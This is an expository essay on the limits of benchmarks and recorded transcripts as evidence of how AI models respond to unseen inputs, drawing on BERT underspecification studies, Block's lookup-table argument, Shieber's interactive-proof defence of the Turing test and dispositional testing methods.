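# Whether fixed test sets and recorded transcripts can show how a model would respond to unseen inputs

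## What a test set records and what its users want to know

People who build, buy or regulate AI models judge them mostly by testing. An evaluator runs a model on a collection of inputs, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests it ought to refuse, and grades its outputs. The collection is a fixed test set if the evaluator chooses the inputs beforehand and the model's answers don't affect them. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, are fixed test sets. Other tests start from transcripts, which are stored records of conversations or agent runs (tasks that a model works through in many steps, using tools such as a web browser). A transcript contains the inputs, the model's replies and any tool results.

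Fixed test sets and recorded transcripts both show what one model did with particular inputs. The people who use the results usually want to know how the model would respond to other inputs. A clinic considering a chatbot for its website wants to know how it would answer patients who have not written yet. That is a question about a disposition, which is how a system would behave under specified conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Past behaviour can be evidence about a disposition, sometimes very good evidence, but inferring a disposition from it takes further assumptions, which differ a good deal from case to case.

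### A hundred models with the same score

One experiment shows how far what a test set records can be from what its users want to know. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (trained further) a hundred copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before and that is tiny by present standards. They trained the copies for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, using a large set of labelled sentence pairs called MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained BERT and saw the same examples. They differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the examples.

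On 9,815 MNLI pairs that no copy had trained on, all hundred copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All hundred were right on 6,526 pairs, and all hundred were wrong on 526. These results would have given someone choosing among the copies little reason to prefer one.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same copies on HANS, a test set built to detect reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. This often works on MNLI, but it fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy on the whole category of pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer ranged from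 5% to 55%.

The copies varied widely in only one of HANS's six main categories. In the other five they behaved fairly alike, and sometimes they all did badly. When the trap was a hypothesis copied from an unbroken stretch of the premise, no copy got above 14%. So a copy's MNLI score didn't show how well it would do on the new pairs, or whether the other copies would do the same. The differences also seem to reflect more than luck with particular sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work which found that the copies that used syntax and the copies that used the shortcut sit in separate basins of the loss landscape, the surface that training descends as it adjusts the weights.

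### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification. A trained model can be treated as a function f from inputs to outputs. If P is the distribution that the training data came from, R(f) is the average error of f on new draws from P. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return any of many different functions whose R(f) is close to the best achievable. A test on further draws from P estimates R(f), which is nearly the same for all these functions. On inputs unlike those drawn from P, the functions can disagree widely without affecting their scores. In the extreme case, a program that looked up stored answers to the test items would score as well as anything else.

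The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues comes from epidemiology. In the standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. For illustration, β = 0.25 with D = 20 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 a day, and they fit the early curve equally well. But the model's formula for the largest share of the population ill at once, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, gives 48% for the first pair and about 1.5% for the second. In the researchers' simulation, the pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

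This differs from a more familiar explanation of why models fail in use, namely that the training data reward the wrong rule. Dermatologists' photographs, for instance, sometimes show ink marks around lesions that a doctor already suspected, and a model that learns to look for ink will do well until the ink is missing. If that were the whole story, identically trained models should fail identically. The hundred BERTs did not, at least on the swapped sentences. (Where they all failed together, the data may be to blame, or the pretrained weights that they all shared.)

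D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with a larger version of the model, pretraining it five times from scratch and fine-tuning each pretrained model twenty times. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. The rank correlation between a copy's MNLI accuracy and its HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. For someone who cared about HANS accuracy, picking the copy with the best MNLI accuracy would have been little better than picking one at random.

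These models are old, and the evidence is mixed on whether scale has fixed the problem. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The larger models' predictions converged again late in training, but the smaller models' never did. However, the measure is an average over text, and predictions converged more slowly and less reliably for rare words than for common ones, so the result may not hold for unusual inputs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) examined refusals in models of up to a billion parameters. Two models built on the same pretraining run agreed almost perfectly on which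 prompts they refused (a correlation of 0.984), while models with the same data and safety training but separate pretraining runs agreed less (0.811). A billion parameters is small, so the size of the effect in the largest current systems is unknown.

### Three inferences from a score

"The model scored 84%" can support at least three kinds of prediction, and they need very different backing.

The most modest claim is that the model would do the same again on the same items. This is nearly trivial for a classifier like BERT, since fixed weights give the same label every time. A chatbot's replies can vary because the software builds them piece by piece. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same question can get a good reply once and a bad one the next time from an unchanged model. Because one recorded reply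 can't show this variation, Chang and colleagues collected 20 replies to each prompt. Even then, a kind of reply that comes up 5% of the time has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 independent draws. Predicting a repeat performance requires enough draws and the same model, instructions and sampling settings, but no assumption about other inputs.

Next comes the prediction that the model would do about as well on new items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that are jointly sufficient for this:

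- the test data are independent of the model, so that, for example, nobody trained the model on them;
- the items are independent draws from one and the same distribution;
- there are enough of them.

Given these, the average error on the test estimates the expected error on new draws, and ordinary statistics gives the margin of error. For a BERT copy that scores 84% on 9,815 pairs, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 9,815), or 0.37 percentage points, so its accuracy on fresh MNLI pairs should lie within about 0.7 points of its score. This is a strong result that critics of benchmarks sometimes give too little attention.

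A claim about how a model performs on new items is separate from a claim about the same items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, gives the two quantities different names. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", as the trade outlet ExecutiveGov summarizes it, is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The two can differ in practice. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a thousand fine-tunings of the smaller BERT model on a paraphrase task. The 15% of runs that did best on one portion of the data held out from training beat the average on another such portion by only 0.09%. Those runs would repeat their lead on the first portion every time they were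 tested on it, but the lead did not extend to new items. With the larger BERT, the differences between runs mostly did extend to new items, so this has to be checked in each case.

The margin of error also applies only to the particular model tested. A claim about a training recipe ("models trained this way score 84%") has to allow for variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 1,000 items, this variation was roughly twice as large as the usual margin of error of ±3.4 percentage points.

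Drawing new test inputs from the same source is harder than it sounds. Researchers tested image classifiers for years on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, long enough for the classifiers to become fitted to its test images. Recht and colleagues, whose 2019 study Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, rebuilt it by following the original collection procedure. Existing classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how they had gathered the images, rather than to over-fitting to the old test, because the drop was smaller for newer and more accurate classifiers. If they are right, they drew from a slightly different source even though they were trying to use the same one.

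Most users need predictions about inputs that come from another source or that somebody else will choose. Adding more test items of the same kind does not help much with this. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. The emeralds examined before that date fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two descriptions imply different colours for emeralds first examined later. Likewise, a model's success on a legal benchmark fits "good at legal reasoning", "good at questions that come with the text needed to answer them" and "good at recognising familiar question patterns". All three descriptions predict the same results on the scored items, but they predict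 different results when a lawyer asks for a memo on the current law with citations.

An evaluator needs other evidence to choose between such descriptions. Reynolds mentions sampling directly from the cases one cares about, deliberately varying the features that might matter, using background knowledge about which differences are likely to be harmless, and repeating the test with new templates, systems or sites. HANS is an example of deliberate variation. It broke the link between shared words and entailment, and the hundred copies then performed differently from one another.

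Classifiers that did better on ImageNet mostly did better on the rebuilt version and on other image collections too, even where all the scores fell. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about how good any of them is. The correlation between MNLI and HANS was only 0.07, but the BERT copies compared there were within about a point of one another on MNLI, while the ImageNet models differed considerably in quality. A large lead on a test is much better evidence of a lead elsewhere than a small one.

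Averages are much less relevant when someone else picks the inputs, because that person may be looking for the exceptions. D'Amour and colleagues showed this in a simple mathematical model of a neural network. Two networks could have the same test error, and no test on ordinary inputs would distinguish them. Yet a small shift in the inputs, calculated from one network's random weights, could triple that network's error while barely changing the other's.

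### Three uses of a transcript

Transcripts also raise the question of whose behaviour the record concerns. Suppose a stored conversation begins with a user asking whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model answers, the user adds that she is pregnant, and the model answers again. The prefix is the part an evaluator keeps as context, up to the point where a model must respond. Here it could be everything through the message about the pregnancy.

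One use of this transcript is to grade the second answer as it stands. The grade applies to the model that wrote the answer. If the developer has since replaced that model, anyone who uses the grade to judge its successor is assuming that the two behave the same way, which is usually in doubt.

Another is replay, in which the evaluator deletes the second answer, gives the new model the conversation up to that point and generates a fresh reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with conversations sampled uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic, and graded only the last turn. OpenAI has also tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The finding now concerns the new model, but it covers only one reply, and the earlier answer about the two medicines still comes from the old model.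 Williams and colleagues call their method a "single-turn approximation" and say that it may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other over several turns, although simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments. Replay also has the problem of sources, because last month's conversations are a good sample of next month's only if people keep asking for similar things once the new model is out.

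The evaluator can also let the new model continue the conversation, but the transcript soon stops supplying the user's replies. If the new model asks how many weeks pregnant the user is, and the old one never did, a person or a program has to supply the answer. The transcript may also lack the outputs of tools the new model calls. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test of this kind for coding agents, which started from 120,000 runs that employees had made with GPT-5.4 and replaced that model with GPT-5.5. Running the new agent on live systems would have been difficult and possibly dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools, using the original run and a copy of the code. The results for GPT-5.5 therefore depend partly on how well the simulator imitates real tools.

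## Why an answer to an unpredictable question proves more than a recorded one

A program that only looks up stored answers can get full marks on a fixed test set. Its answers are reproduced responses, meaning that they come from stored answers to those specific inputs rather than from an ability to handle inputs of that kind. A single reproduced response can look exactly like one the model worked out. Philosophers argued about such machines decades before chatbot benchmarks existed, and their argument helps explain why it matters whether a system could have prepared for a question.

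### Block's lookup table

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass with only "the intelligence of a toaster". If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because people can only type so much in that time. Block imagines programmers listing every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by writing down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one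 of them. The list contains a suitable continuation for whatever the judge types, so the machine only has to search it.

Block argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The machine has that capacity and isn't intelligent, so he concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method. Philosophers still use the table. Pruss (2024), for example, treats it as a good a priori argument that a machine can pass Turing's test.

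Suppose a clinic wants to know how a chatbot would answer its patients. If the chatbot were Block's machine, good test results would not mislead the clinic, because the machine's table has a sensible reply to every input for the first hour of conversation. A far smaller table, with entries only for the test questions, would mislead the clinic. It would be easy to build and would get the same marks. The clinic would need to tell that table from a system that can handle other questions, whether or not Block is right about intelligence.

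Block considers the objection that a table compiled last year has no sensible reply to a question about this morning's news. He answers that the programmers could imitate somebody who has been out of touch for 25 years, like Robinson Crusoe, or could keep updating the table. This seems a fair defence of his argument about intelligence, since an intelligent person may know nothing about the news. But the objection also suggests a practical way to detect a small table, which is to ask about something that didn't exist when the programmers compiled it.

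### Ninety questions

Suppose a system fails on 5% of the possible questions, and an evaluator draws 90 of them at random after the developer has finished the system. The system has about a 1% chance (0.95^90) of getting all 90 right. If the developer knows the 90 questions beforehand, a lookup table containing their answers always passes, even if it can't answer any other question. If half of the questions leak and the developer stores the answers to those, the system that fails on 5% has about a 10% chance (0.95^45) of passing.

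In all these cases, a pass leaves the same record of ninety questions with ninety right answers. That record becomes strong evidence only when it also includes how the questions were chosen and who knew them.

The 1% still holds if the evaluator draws the 90 questions a year in advance and keeps them away from the developer and out of the training data. A fixed test set is weak evidence when the system's developers or training process had access to it, as has happened with real benchmarks. Otherwise, it can be as good as live questioning.

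The 1% is the probability that a system this bad would pass, which is different from the probability that a system that passed is this bad. Suppose a developer builds a hundred versions, each of which fails on 5% of the space, tests each on 90 fresh questions and publishes only the best result. The chance that at least one version gets full marks is about 63%. Even if every test was run honestly, the published result is nearly worthless without the other ninety-nine.

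The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses the same kind of reasoning to defend Turing's test against Block. He starts with a partly red dartboard. If you throw 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red, the red region probably covers more than half the board. Shieber then defines a system as having a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks, including those that nobody will ever type. The judge draws k sequences at random and passes the system if it handles more than three quarters of them. The probability that a system without the capacity passes is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and 1 in 140 million for k = 300. This bound is cautious, since the exact binomial probability for k = 100 is below one in a million.

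The formula does not include the number of possible questions, so a hundred random questions reveal as much about a huge set as about a small one. A modest number of questions can therefore support a conclusion about astronomically many others. The formula also does not depend on how the system works inside, so the result holds for a table, a person or a neural network.

Shieber's result does depend on a lower standard than Block's. Block's definition requires sensible replies to whatever the judge might say, while Shieber requires them only more than half the time. That is reasonable for a Turing test, since people also misread questions and talk nonsense. A clinic, however, couldn't use a chatbot that is sensible 60% of the time. The clinic can set a higher threshold and ask more questions, but no finite number of passes on random questions can prove that the failure rate is zero.

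### How big the table would have to be

Random questions quickly reveal when a system is only looking up answers in a small table. There are 90,000 × 90,000, or 8.1 billion, ways to multiply one five-digit number by another, and a table with a million answers covers about one in 8,000 of them. A single random question would nearly always be missing from the table.

Unpredictable questions can't expose Block's full table, because it really does have the capacity they test for. Shieber responds by calculating how much storage the table would need. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five bits per word, so someone speaking 200 words a minute produces about 17 bits a second. Every further second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber then takes an extremely generous estimate of how much the universe could store, 10^200 bits, by assuming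 one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics allows. A table covering everything the judge might say would exceed even that after about 670 bits of the judge's speech, which is 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

A second paper by Shieber, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), refines the calculation. A table that filled the universe could last at most 36.6 seconds in a Turing test. The limit falls to 26.9 seconds if replies must reach the judge in a useful time, because signals could take billions of years to cross a memory that large. For a machine closer to something people could build, with a radius of one mile and a terabit stored in every cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

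Block had already considered the size of his machine. He estimated that an hour's test allows about 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but replied that the machine only has to be logically possible to be a counterexample to a definition. Shieber accepts this, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Block also points out that repairing the definition by limiting a system's storage makes intelligence depend on what goes on inside the system, which is what he set out to show. Shieber's point is more useful for testing a real system, though, because a complete table can't explain how a system passes long enough conversations on freely chosen subjects.

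The storage argument depends on a judge who might say anything, but real judges are more predictable. If a judge picks every question from a stock of 1,000, there are a billion possible sequences of three questions, and a table of a billion short replies fits on a laptop. If the right reply doesn't depend on what came before, 1,000 entries are enough. A participant in an online discussion of *The flawed Turing test* similarly argued that the rapid growth in the number of possible conversations favours the judge, but a developer who reads about a clever question can always store its answer.

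The argument also allows for machines that are only partly tables. Block suggests combining a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's remarks into questions. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman later showed how well evasion could work. The American Conservative's *The Turing Test Gimmick* describes a 2014 event at which 30 judges held five-minute text conversations and a third of them took the program for a human. Five minutes is far beyond Shieber's limit for a pure table. But in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program whether a chatbot could do better by searching the web for plausible answers, and it repeated most of his question, broke off mid-sentence and proposed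 a change of subject.

Chatbots have improved a lot since then, but the episode shows that Shieber's calculation assumes somebody has already decided which answers are sensible. If judges accept a dodge as sensible, unpredictable questions won't help, because a dodge suits almost any question.

### The cave and the edited tape

Shieber took the idea of an interactive proof from theoretical computer science, where Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced it in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier by answering her random challenges, whereas in an ordinary proof one person writes down an argument that anybody can check. The verifier accepts a small, known chance of being wrong, which shrinks with more rounds.

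*How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* (Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, 1989) gives a well-known illustration. The entrance to a cave forks into two passages that both look like dead ends, but magic words open a hidden door between them. Mick Ali wants to show a television reporter that he knows the words without revealing them. He goes in alone and walks down one of the passages. The reporter then comes as far as the fork, flips a coin and calls out the side on which Mick must come out. Mick can always obey if he knows the words, but otherwise he can obey only when he is already on that side, which is half the time. In the story he succeeds forty times in a row, but twenty would be convincing, since someone who didn't know the words would have a 1/2^20 chance of succeeding every time, or about one in a million.

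A jealous reporter from another network then films an actor who doesn't know the words. About half of the takes fail, and the reporter cuts them, so a tape with twenty successes needs only about 40 takes on average. In front of a witness, the actor would have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. When the two networks go to court, the judges can't tell the tapes apart.

Quisquater and colleagues add a second way to fake the tape. The reporter and the actor agree beforehand on a random-looking list of lefts and rights, and the reporter only pretends to choose. The actor then succeeds on every take, so the tape needs no editing. This is the same trick as the table with 90 entries. The edited tape corresponds to the developer who tests a hundred versions and publishes the best.

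Cryptographers want recordings to be this easy to fake. If someone who lacks the secret can produce a recording that nobody can distinguish from the genuine one, then the genuine one can't reveal the secret. A zero-knowledge proof uses this idea to let the verifier learn that a claim is true and nothing else. But the recording doesn't convince anyone else. The first reporter has good reason to believe Mick because he knows that he flipped a fair coin and that Mick couldn't foresee the result, but the viewers at home know neither of these things.

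Interactive proofs can even test an ability that the verifier lacks. In Shieber's example, a prover claims that two large networks of points and lines differ in more than the labels on their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, relabels its points at random and asks the prover which one it came from. If the two have the same structure, the prover can only guess. The verifier can check the answer without comparing the networks, because she knows which one she picked. An evaluator can test a model in a similar way by starting with an answer and constructing a hard question that leads to it. But a transcript of the exchange is trivial to fake, because the verifier could have written the correct answers herself.

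Shieber points out that the same goes for conversations with a machine. A judge could write a sensible conversation without any machine. She could also keep to a subject that she knows the program handles well, which he calls a "cooked demo". Someone who reads ten impressive chatbot transcripts is in the same position as the television audience, because they can't tell how many others the publisher threw away. A reviewer of Shieber's paper objected that readers of scientific papers weren't in the laboratory either. Shieber agreed, and replied that they rely on a publishing system in which false results tend to come to light when others can't repeat them. So transcripts can be good evidence for people who weren't there, if they have reason to trust the procedure. An evaluator can give them a reason by announcing in advance how questions will be drawn and by releasing every run.

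Live questioning also has a gap, because it doesn't show whose ability produced the answers. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Both judges ask unpredictable questions and get fresh, intelligent answers written by the other judge. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about a particular system therefore has to know what else it is connected to.

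### Where a model differs from the cave

In replay, the model writes a new answer to the last question of a stored conversation, which may be a year old. If the developer didn't train the model on that conversation or use it in any other way, the answer could no more have been prepared in advance than an answer to a question somebody thought of this morning. That reply is therefore closer to an answer to an unpredictable question than to a recorded one, although the earlier replies in the conversation are still recordings.

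The court also had only the tapes, whereas someone who doubts a published result can often ask the model the same questions again, or new ones, as long as the developer keeps the same version available.

The cave is also simpler than a language model because Mick either knows the words or doesn't, and if he doesn't, each round has an even chance of exposing him. A model may fail on only a narrow range of questions. Suppose the clinic's chatbot goes wrong only on questions about medicines in pregnancy. If these make up 5% of what patients ask, a random sample of 90 patient questions has a 99% chance of including at least one. If they make up one in a thousand, the sample has about a 91% chance of including none.

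Shieber's calculation also requires independent draws from a well-defined space, so ninety rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single question. His own space is all possible sequences of remarks, which nobody can sample in practice, and a uniform sample of all typable text would be mostly gibberish. He acknowledges that real judges choose questions based on earlier answers, which he thinks can expose a weak system faster, but the simple formula doesn't cover that case.

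Any actual sample comes from a narrower source than all the questions a model could receive, and the results support conclusions only about that source. Suppose a clinic tests its chatbot on 90 questions sampled from last year's messages, and the chatbot answers them all correctly. If the clinic then opens a maternity ward, questions about pregnancy might rise from one in a thousand to one in five. The perfect score would still be correct for last year's patients, but the chatbot could now be giving bad advice every day.

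## Stating the behaviour to be tested and varying its conditions

The clinic that opened a maternity ward would have been better prepared if it had tested questions about medicines in pregnancy separately. Suppose its chatbot fails on half of those questions and on 1% of all others. If one question in a thousand is about medicines in pregnancy, the chatbot fails about 1% of the time overall (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01). If one in five is, it fails 10.8% of the time. The clinic could not work out the second figure from the first, but with the two separate rates it can calculate the overall rate for any mix of questions, as long as the rate within each group stays the same.

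To get separate rates, an evaluator has to decide which behaviour to count and which conditions to vary. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) set out a general method for this in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* and argue that most current testing skips it.

### A probability that depends on conditions

Voudouris and colleagues treat capabilities and propensities as two kinds of disposition. A capability varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of steps in a calculation. A propensity varies with the incentives in a situation, such as how hard a user pleads for something the model ought to refuse. They write both in the same form:

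p(v | π, θ)

- v is the behaviour that the evaluator counts, for example giving the correct final answer.
- π stands for the conditions, meaning measurable properties of the task or situation (it has nothing to do with circles). There are usually several, so π is a list of values, such as three steps and four-digit numbers.
- θ stands for whatever properties of the system affect the outcome. Nobody observes these directly, but they stay the same as long as the system does.
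- p is the probability of v, given the conditions and the system.

For a wine glass, v is breaking, π is the force of the blow and θ is the glass's material and thickness. The glass's fragility is the whole relation between force and the chance of breaking, and striking it once gives only a single result.

Measuring such a relation takes four steps. The evaluator first defines the system being tested, which could be a bare model, a model with its instructions and safety filters, or a complete product with search tools. The evaluator then forms a hypothesis about which conditions affect the behaviour. The third step is to choose a way to measure those conditions that doesn't depend on the system's performance, because otherwise "difficult" would only mean "whatever this system gets wrong". Finally, the evaluator varies the conditions, collects enough replies at each setting to allow for randomness,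 and estimates how the probability of the behaviour changes. These steps don't require knowing what happens inside the model.

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate the method with arithmetic. The behaviour is a correct final answer, and the conditions are the number of steps, the number of digits and how much carrying the sums involve. Anyone can determine these conditions from a problem before testing a model on it. The resulting curve or surface might show accuracy falling gradually as numbers get longer and collapsing beyond a certain number of steps.

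The paper's second illustration is the propensity to be honest under pressure. The conditions are how well the user justifies a request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether anything suggests that somebody is monitoring the conversation. These affect what the model is inclined to do but not its competence. However, the paper counts whether the model gives disallowed advice, which is different from honesty, because a model could refuse while lying about its reasons. This mismatch is a good argument for the paper's method, since writing down v makes it easy to spot.

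### Which system has the disposition

The simplest way to define a disposition is with a conditional. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample in which a dead electrical wire is connected to a device that makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, so the simple definition counts the wire as live, but it is dead for as long as nothing touches it. The device can also work in reverse and cut off a live wire at the first touch. In both cases touching the wire changes it, so the test gives the wrong result for whether the wire was live beforehand. David Lewis proposed a revised definition in 1997. Roughly, an object has a disposition if it now has some property that, if the object kept it for long enough, would combine with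 the stimulus to cause the response.

A chatbot service can resemble Martin's wire if it passes every message about medicines to a second, more careful model. A tester who asks about medicines will get safe answers, and "if a patient asked about medicines, the reply would be safe" is true of the service. But the test gives no information about how the first model would reply, because that model never received the question. The test is therefore not evidence that the first model would give safe answers if it were used alone in another product.

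A glass in a padded box survives a fall but is still fragile, and philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a model behind a filter that blocks harmful replies. The model's tendency to write them is unchanged, and only the combination of model and filter is safe. They think neither the model nor the combination is always the right subject to test. The clinic's patients will only use the combination, but a developer who plans to release the model without the filter needs to know about the model itself. Even someone interested in the combination may want to test both, because the filter can fail, just as a glass can break in its box if shaken hard enough.

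A capability can also stay hidden because the model doesn't attempt the task. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that, roughly, a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper's main contribution is to make this idea precise enough to apply to language models. On this view, a model's refusal to answer a chemistry question is evidence about its propensities and leaves open whether it could have answered. A benchmark that marks refusals as errors therefore measures a mix of propensity and capability, and a low score shows a lack of capability only if there is reason to think that the model was trying.

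### Two models that both average 70%

Researchers usually report a capability as an average score, such as 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without any theory of how heat makes liquids expand. Someone dips eight indicators in the tea: a piece of chocolate, two people's hands, and several glass tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark on it. He notes whether the chocolate melts, the person flinches or the liquid passes the mark. Five of the eight respond, so he reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea does tend to give a higher figure, but a different set of indicators would have given a different figure, and there is no way to extend the scale to anything hotter.

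An invented example shows what an average can hide. Suppose a test contains arithmetic problems with one to five steps, in equal numbers for each length. A model's chance of solving a problem with d steps is 1/(1 + e^(k(d − c))), where c is the number of steps at which it gets half of the problems right and k is how steeply its accuracy falls. Model A has c = 4 and k = 2, and Model B has c = 6.4 and k = 0.25.

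| Steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 79% |
| 2 | 98% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 12% | 59% |
| Average on the test | 70% | 70% |
| 8 (not on the test) | 0% | 40% |

The test score gives no reason to prefer either model, but A is the better choice for a shop that needs two-step sums, while only B has any chance on eight steps. Which model is more capable also depends on the accuracy required. B reaches the 50% mark at a higher number of steps than A, but a user who needs at least 90% accuracy can rely only on A, and only for up to two steps.

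The figures for eight steps assume that the curves keep their shape beyond the tested range. An evaluator would have to check this with some longer problems. If new problems come in the same proportions as on the test, 70% is still the right prediction for both models. But many benchmarks don't start from a representative sample. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than a quarter relied on items that were convenient to collect, and fewer than one in six used a statistical test to support comparisons.

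Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, is a more sophisticated way to analyse scores. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that system j answers item i correctly is

e^(θj − bi) / (1 + e^(θj − bi))

where θj is the system's ability and bi is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the system has a 50% chance. When ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and at two units it is 88%. A program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems got which items right.

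Voudouris and colleagues object that an item's difficulty then means only that many systems failed on it. Two items can have the same difficulty for different reasons, and the estimates wouldn't help anyone write a new item of a chosen difficulty or predict the result on an untried item. The researchers add that the estimates change when stronger or weaker systems join the analysis, although a system's capability can't depend on which others were tested. But if the Rasch model fits the data, adding systems shifts the zero of the scale without changing the differences between systems. The problem arises when the Rasch model doesn't fit, as with models A and B. It always gives the same ability estimate to systems with the same number of right answers on the same items, so A and B would get equal estimates.

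The objection is to using item response theory without a theory of what makes items difficult. Psychologists who study working memory can use their theories to predict which lists people will find harder to recall, then check those predictions statistically. An extension of item response theory called the linear logistic test model calculates an item's difficulty from features known in advance, for instance by adding a fixed amount for each extra step. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that such models can extend to new items.

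### Changing one condition at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a condition matters is to change only that condition. Linguists call two words or sentences that differ in a single feature a minimal pair. For the clinic, one pair could be a question about a painkiller and the same question with "I am pregnant" added, which ought to change the answer. In another pair, only the patient's name differs, and the answer ought to stay the same. A single pair may give an odd result because of its wording, so an evaluator needs many pairs, with several replies to each prompt.

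Templates can produce many such variations. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic from 100 problems in GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. *LPDS* (2026) explains that each template keeps the structure of a problem and its step-by-step solution but leaves the names, numbers and other details open. A problem about Maria's 12 apples can become one about Omar's 17 pencils. A model that can solve the first should do about as well on the second. According to *Reason from Future* (2025), Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly in all the models they tested.

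*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) compares the original results for 15 small models with a new run of the same test. In the new run, all fifteen did worse on the variants than on the 100 original problems, but eight of the drops were under 4 percentage points. The largest was Phi-2's, from 60% to 39.7%, while Gemma-2-27b-it fell only from 90% to 87.6%. A score near 50% on 100 problems has a standard error of 5 points, so chance could account for many of the individual drops. The fact that all fifteen scores fell is stronger evidence than any single drop, but the models all faced the same 100 originals, which may have had easier numbers than the variants. The originals are also the problems most likely to have appeared in training data.

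These are small models from 2023 and 2024. Leading models now solve nearly all problems at this level, so a drop of a few points among the older models is weak evidence about the leading ones. The technique is still in use. *LPDS* reuses the 100 templates, with longer lists of names and objects, to make problems harder without changing their logic. GSM-Symbolic also has two harder versions, which add one or two conditions to each problem, according to *Reason from Future*. Lower accuracy on those versions is expected because the demands have changed, so the results belong on the response curve, whereas a drop after a change of names suggests that something irrelevant affects the model.

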